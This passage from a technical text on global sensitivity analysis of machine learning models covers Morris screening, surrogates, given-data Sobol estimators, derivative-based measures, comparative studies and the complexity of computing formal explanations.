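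Grouping produces no scores for individual members, so anyone who needs them has to analyze the important groups again in more detail. A group's score also depends on its size. When van Stein and colleagues formed groups of unequal size from correlated neighbors, larger groups tended to score higher, and one group with no relevant positions still received a noticeable score.

The Morris method can also miss a group of inputs whose effects cancel out. In the example function, moving x2 and x3 together from −0.5 to 0.5 leaves their product unchanged, so that step has an elementary effect of zero. Estimating Sobol indices avoids this problem because it draws new values for x2 and x3 independently.

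### Screening before a full analysis

When it isn't clear which features belong together, analysts can screen them with Morris walks, as they do for simulators. For a model with 10,000 features, ten walks take about 100,000 forward passes. If screening leaves 50 features, computing their Sobol indices with N = 1,000 takes another 52,000. Without screening, computing the indices for all 10,000 features would take about 10 million.

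The saving depends on the discarded features being unimportant. A few walks can miss a feature that matters only under rare conditions. If a feature affects the output in 1% of steps, ten walks have a 90% chance of missing it. Many small effects can also add up, as they did in the battery simulator.

### Surrogates

A *surrogate* is a function that is fitted to a model's outputs, takes little compute to run, and is analyzed in the model's place. An analyst runs the original model a limited number of times, trains the surrogate on the results, and then runs the surrogate as often as necessary. The polynomial chaos expansions used for the weld photographs are surrogates, and an analyst can calculate the indices directly from their coefficients. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that surrogates add uncertainty and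 make it harder to see how the inputs affect the original model's results.

The surrogate's unexplained variance limits the error in its total indices. Suppose the surrogate fails to explain a share e of the original model's variance, and a feature's total index is calculated for both models with that variance as the denominator. The square roots of the two indices then differ by at most √e. A feature that the surrogate ignores can therefore have a true total index as high as e.

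Hahn and colleagues trained a network to imitate Level E, a simulator of radioactive leakage from a nuclear waste site with 12 uncertain inputs. The network explained 97.4% of the variance, so e is 0.026. The flow rate of the stream near the site had a total index of 0.66 in the network. In the worst case, its true index in the simulator could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.95. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the network's indices agreed with published ones from the simulator itself.

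That surrogate was trained on 50,000 runs, while the two-table scheme would have needed only 14,000 with N = 1,000. A surrogate saves time only if it needs few training runs or the runs already exist. Hahn and colleagues also tested a standard function with three inputs, where about 200 runs were enough to estimate the mean dimension accurately.

Surrogates offer little help when a network has thousands of separate features. A quadratic polynomial in ten factors has 66 coefficients, but one in 150,528 features has about 11 billion. Fitting them all is infeasible without strong assumptions about which ones are zero. Surrogates are more practical after the analyst has reduced the features to a few groups or named factors.

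### Estimating indices from existing data

*Given-data* methods estimate Sobol indices from any random sample of inputs and outputs. To estimate the first-order index of a feature, sort the samples into bins by the value of that feature, measure the variance of the output within each bin, and compare the average with the total variance:

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σₖ Pₖ·Vₖ / Var(f)

Pₖ is the share of samples in bin k and Vₖ is the variance of their outputs. If the feature matters by itself, samples in the same bin have similar outputs and the index is high. The method uses the same N samples for every feature, so the number of forward passes doesn't depend on d. If the outputs are already recorded, the method needs no new passes.

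These methods mainly lose information about interactions. Estimating total indices this way requires bins in many dimensions and far more samples, so in practice people estimate only first-order indices. For the worked function, these methods would assign zero to both x2 and x3.

A different problem is that when features are dependent, a feature's first-order index can include the effects of other features. If x3 always equals x2, the index of x2 is high even for a network that uses only x3. In real photographs, a pixel would likewise get credit for the effects of neighboring pixels correlated with it.

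*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models with more than 10,000 inputs. At that size, the samples may not fit in memory. The paper's streaming method uses an initial batch to set the bins, then processes further batches one at a time, keeping only a count, a mean and a variance for each bin.

They also found a bias in the usual choice of bins, which gives every bin the same number of samples. When an input is normally distributed, its extreme values are rare, so the outermost bins are wide. If the output changes a lot within such a bin, the formula counts this change as variation caused by other inputs, and the index comes out too low. In one test, the bias was still substantial with 100,000 samples.

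The function f = x² shows the effect. If x is its only input and has a standard normal distribution, the true index is 1. With 50 equally filled bins, the estimate settles at about 0.93, and adding more samples doesn't bring it closer to 1. With 50 bins of equal width between −4 and 4, it settles at about 0.996, because the outermost bins are narrower and contain few samples. Equal widths aren't always better, because a nearly empty bin gives a poor estimate of the variance. Portone and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on the function.

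They applied the method to networks that run on analog hardware, which stores each weight as an electrical conductance with a random error. The inputs to the analysis were the weights rather than the features of an image, and the question was which weights most need to be stored precisely:

| | Satellite image network | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Samples | 50,000 | 750,000 |
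| Weights kept as relevant | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their first-order indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The two-table scheme with N = 1,000 would have needed 174 million runs for the classifier. It was also unusable because conductances can't be set exactly on the hardware. Storing all 750,000 samples would have taken about a terabyte, while the bin statistics fit in a fraction of a gigabyte.

With so many inputs, noise can easily overwhelm the indices. Portone and colleagues tested a function of 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices add up to 0.35. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates alone added up to 4.37. They use the negative estimates, which must be errors, to measure the noise, and keep only indices more than four times its standard deviation. The remaining indices added up to 0.18 with 1,000 samples and 0.29 with 100,000. Both sums are below the true 0.35, so the filter also removed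 some real effects.

The satellite result is sensitive to this threshold. Lowering it from four standard deviations to three raises the sum from 0.96 to 1.14, a value that is impossible for independent inputs. The classifier's low sum suggests that much of the variance comes from interactions, which the method can't attribute to particular weights.

### Derivative-based global measures

If gradients are available, they offer another way to avoid the factor d. The *derivative-based global sensitivity measure* of a feature is its average squared derivative over the input distribution:

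νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

Each random input needs one forward and one backward pass. With 100 random inputs, this takes the equivalent of 200 to 300 forward passes, whether there are ten features or 150,528.

The worked function's derivatives with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 4·x3 and 4·x2, so the measures are 1, 5.33 and 5.33. Squaring the derivatives keeps positive and negative slopes from canceling, and x2 and x3 correctly rank above x1. With 100 random inputs, the standard error of the measure for x2 is about 9% of the measure's value.

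These measures also limit the total Sobol indices. Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, give the bound for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. For an independent, uniform input with a range of length L, it becomes

Tᵢ ≤ (L²/π²) · νᵢ / Var(f)

The inputs of the worked function have L = 2, so the bounds for x1, x2 and x3 are 0.19, 1.02 and 1.02. The first bound proves that x1 is involved in at most 19% of the variance. The other two add no information, since no total index can exceed 1. A low bound is therefore a safe reason to discard a feature, but a high bound isn't evidence that the feature matters.

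If the function is linear in each input while the others stay fixed, replacing π² with 12 turns the bound into an equality. Networks generally don't meet this condition, but the worked function does, so the formula gives its exact total indices of 0.158, 0.842 and 0.842.

Tiny ripples in a function can make even the ranking of inputs wrong. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the worked function never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it raises the measure for x1 from 1 to about 51, well above the 5.33 for x2. The ripple is irrelevant for large input changes, and it would hardly affect the results of Morris walks, because they measure the effects of large steps.

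Duan and Ökten add terms for pairs of features, each equal to half the absolute value of E[∂f/∂xᵢ · ∂f/∂xⱼ], and describe them as accounting for interactions. But these terms don't measure interaction in the sense used here. The average product of the derivatives is zero for x2 and x3 in the worked function, which interact strongly, and 1 for x1 + x2, which has no interaction.

### Comparisons of global methods

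Van Stein and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking inputs on 24 test functions with 2 to 64 inputs. The Morris method gave the most stable results across sample sizes. They measured stability by comparing each method's results with its own results from the largest sample, so, as they note, a method that always returned the same wrong answer would have scored perfectly. The smallest samples also put Sobol indices at a severe disadvantage, because with 64 inputs, a budget of about 128 runs allowed only two repetitions.

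In tests on random linear functions with up to 8,192 inputs, linear regression and the Morris method were the most accurate, even with few samples, while Sobol indices did well when the sample was large enough. These tests strongly favor the Morris method because every elementary effect in a linear function equals the input's coefficient, so a single walk ranks all the inputs perfectly. The results support using the Morris method to screen many inputs, but they don't show how well it handles interactions.

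In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) tested the methods on a neural network that classifies digits from 784 pixels with 99% accuracy. They ranked the pixels with each method, then measured how well digits could be classified from only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels. Morris scores and total Sobol indices gave the best results, and Morris scores did best when only 84 pixels were left. This is further evidence that Sobol indices can be useful with far more than tens of inputs.

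The derivative-based measure gave inconsistent results, perhaps because of small ripples in the network. The total index from FAST, a method that varies each input at its own frequency and detects those frequencies in the output, was also inconsistent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the number of samples ranged from 50 for Morris and 300 for Sobol to 1,000 for the derivative-based measure. The comparison also tests whether the chosen pixels contain enough information to recognize a digit, rather than whether the methods predict how the network responds when those pixels change.

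### The cost of a guarantee

All these methods estimate averages from samples. Proving that something holds for every possible input is harder, and computer scientists have studied how hard it is for different kinds of models.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) considers classifiers whose features are either on or off. A set of features is *sufficient* for an input if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is *globally* sufficient if it is sufficient for every input.

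Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income, or who has both savings and a steady job. For an applicant with all three, high income is the smallest sufficient set, but savings and a steady job together are also sufficient. The smallest globally sufficient set contains all three features, because each of them affects the decision for some applicant.

Finding the smallest set can be harder for one input or for all inputs, depending on the model:

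| Model | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder.

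For one input to a linear classifier, each feature makes a known contribution to the score, so explaining the decision only requires selecting the features that most support it until the rest can't change it. The global version requires checking whether some combination of the other features could bring the score close enough to the threshold for a given feature to change the decision. This is as hard as the subset-sum problem of determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

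For decision trees, the smallest sufficient set is easier to find globally than locally because there are fewer candidates. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one globally sufficient set has no unnecessary features, so trying to remove each feature once, in any order, will find it. A single input can have exponentially many locally sufficient sets of different sizes with no unnecessary features, and the order of removal determines which one the search finds.

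The same argument shows that the global version is easier for networks, but even checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete. Network verification software can attempt these checks, and the global search needs only one per feature. The result may not be worth the effort, though, because a pixel belongs to the global set if it can change the decision for even one image. The set for an image classifier therefore probably includes nearly every pixel.

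Allowing exceptions doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews results for sets of features that preserve the decision only with a given probability. Finding such a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although the version without exceptions takes polynomial time.

Exact SHAP scores are also hard to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves this for neural networks, even when the background is a single baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that for binarized networks, a simplified kind, computing the scores remains hard even if the number of layers is fixed, but becomes efficient if the width and sparsity are fixed.

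These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates. For example, Bassan and colleagues prove that computing the exact share of changed inputs on which a neural network's decision stays the same is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. But a random sample of changed inputs is enough to estimate that share, as described earlier.

Sampling is less helpful to a loan applicant who wants to get a different decision by changing as few features as possible. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, finding the smallest set of features to change takes polynomial time if the bank uses a decision tree, but is NP-hard if it uses a neural network.
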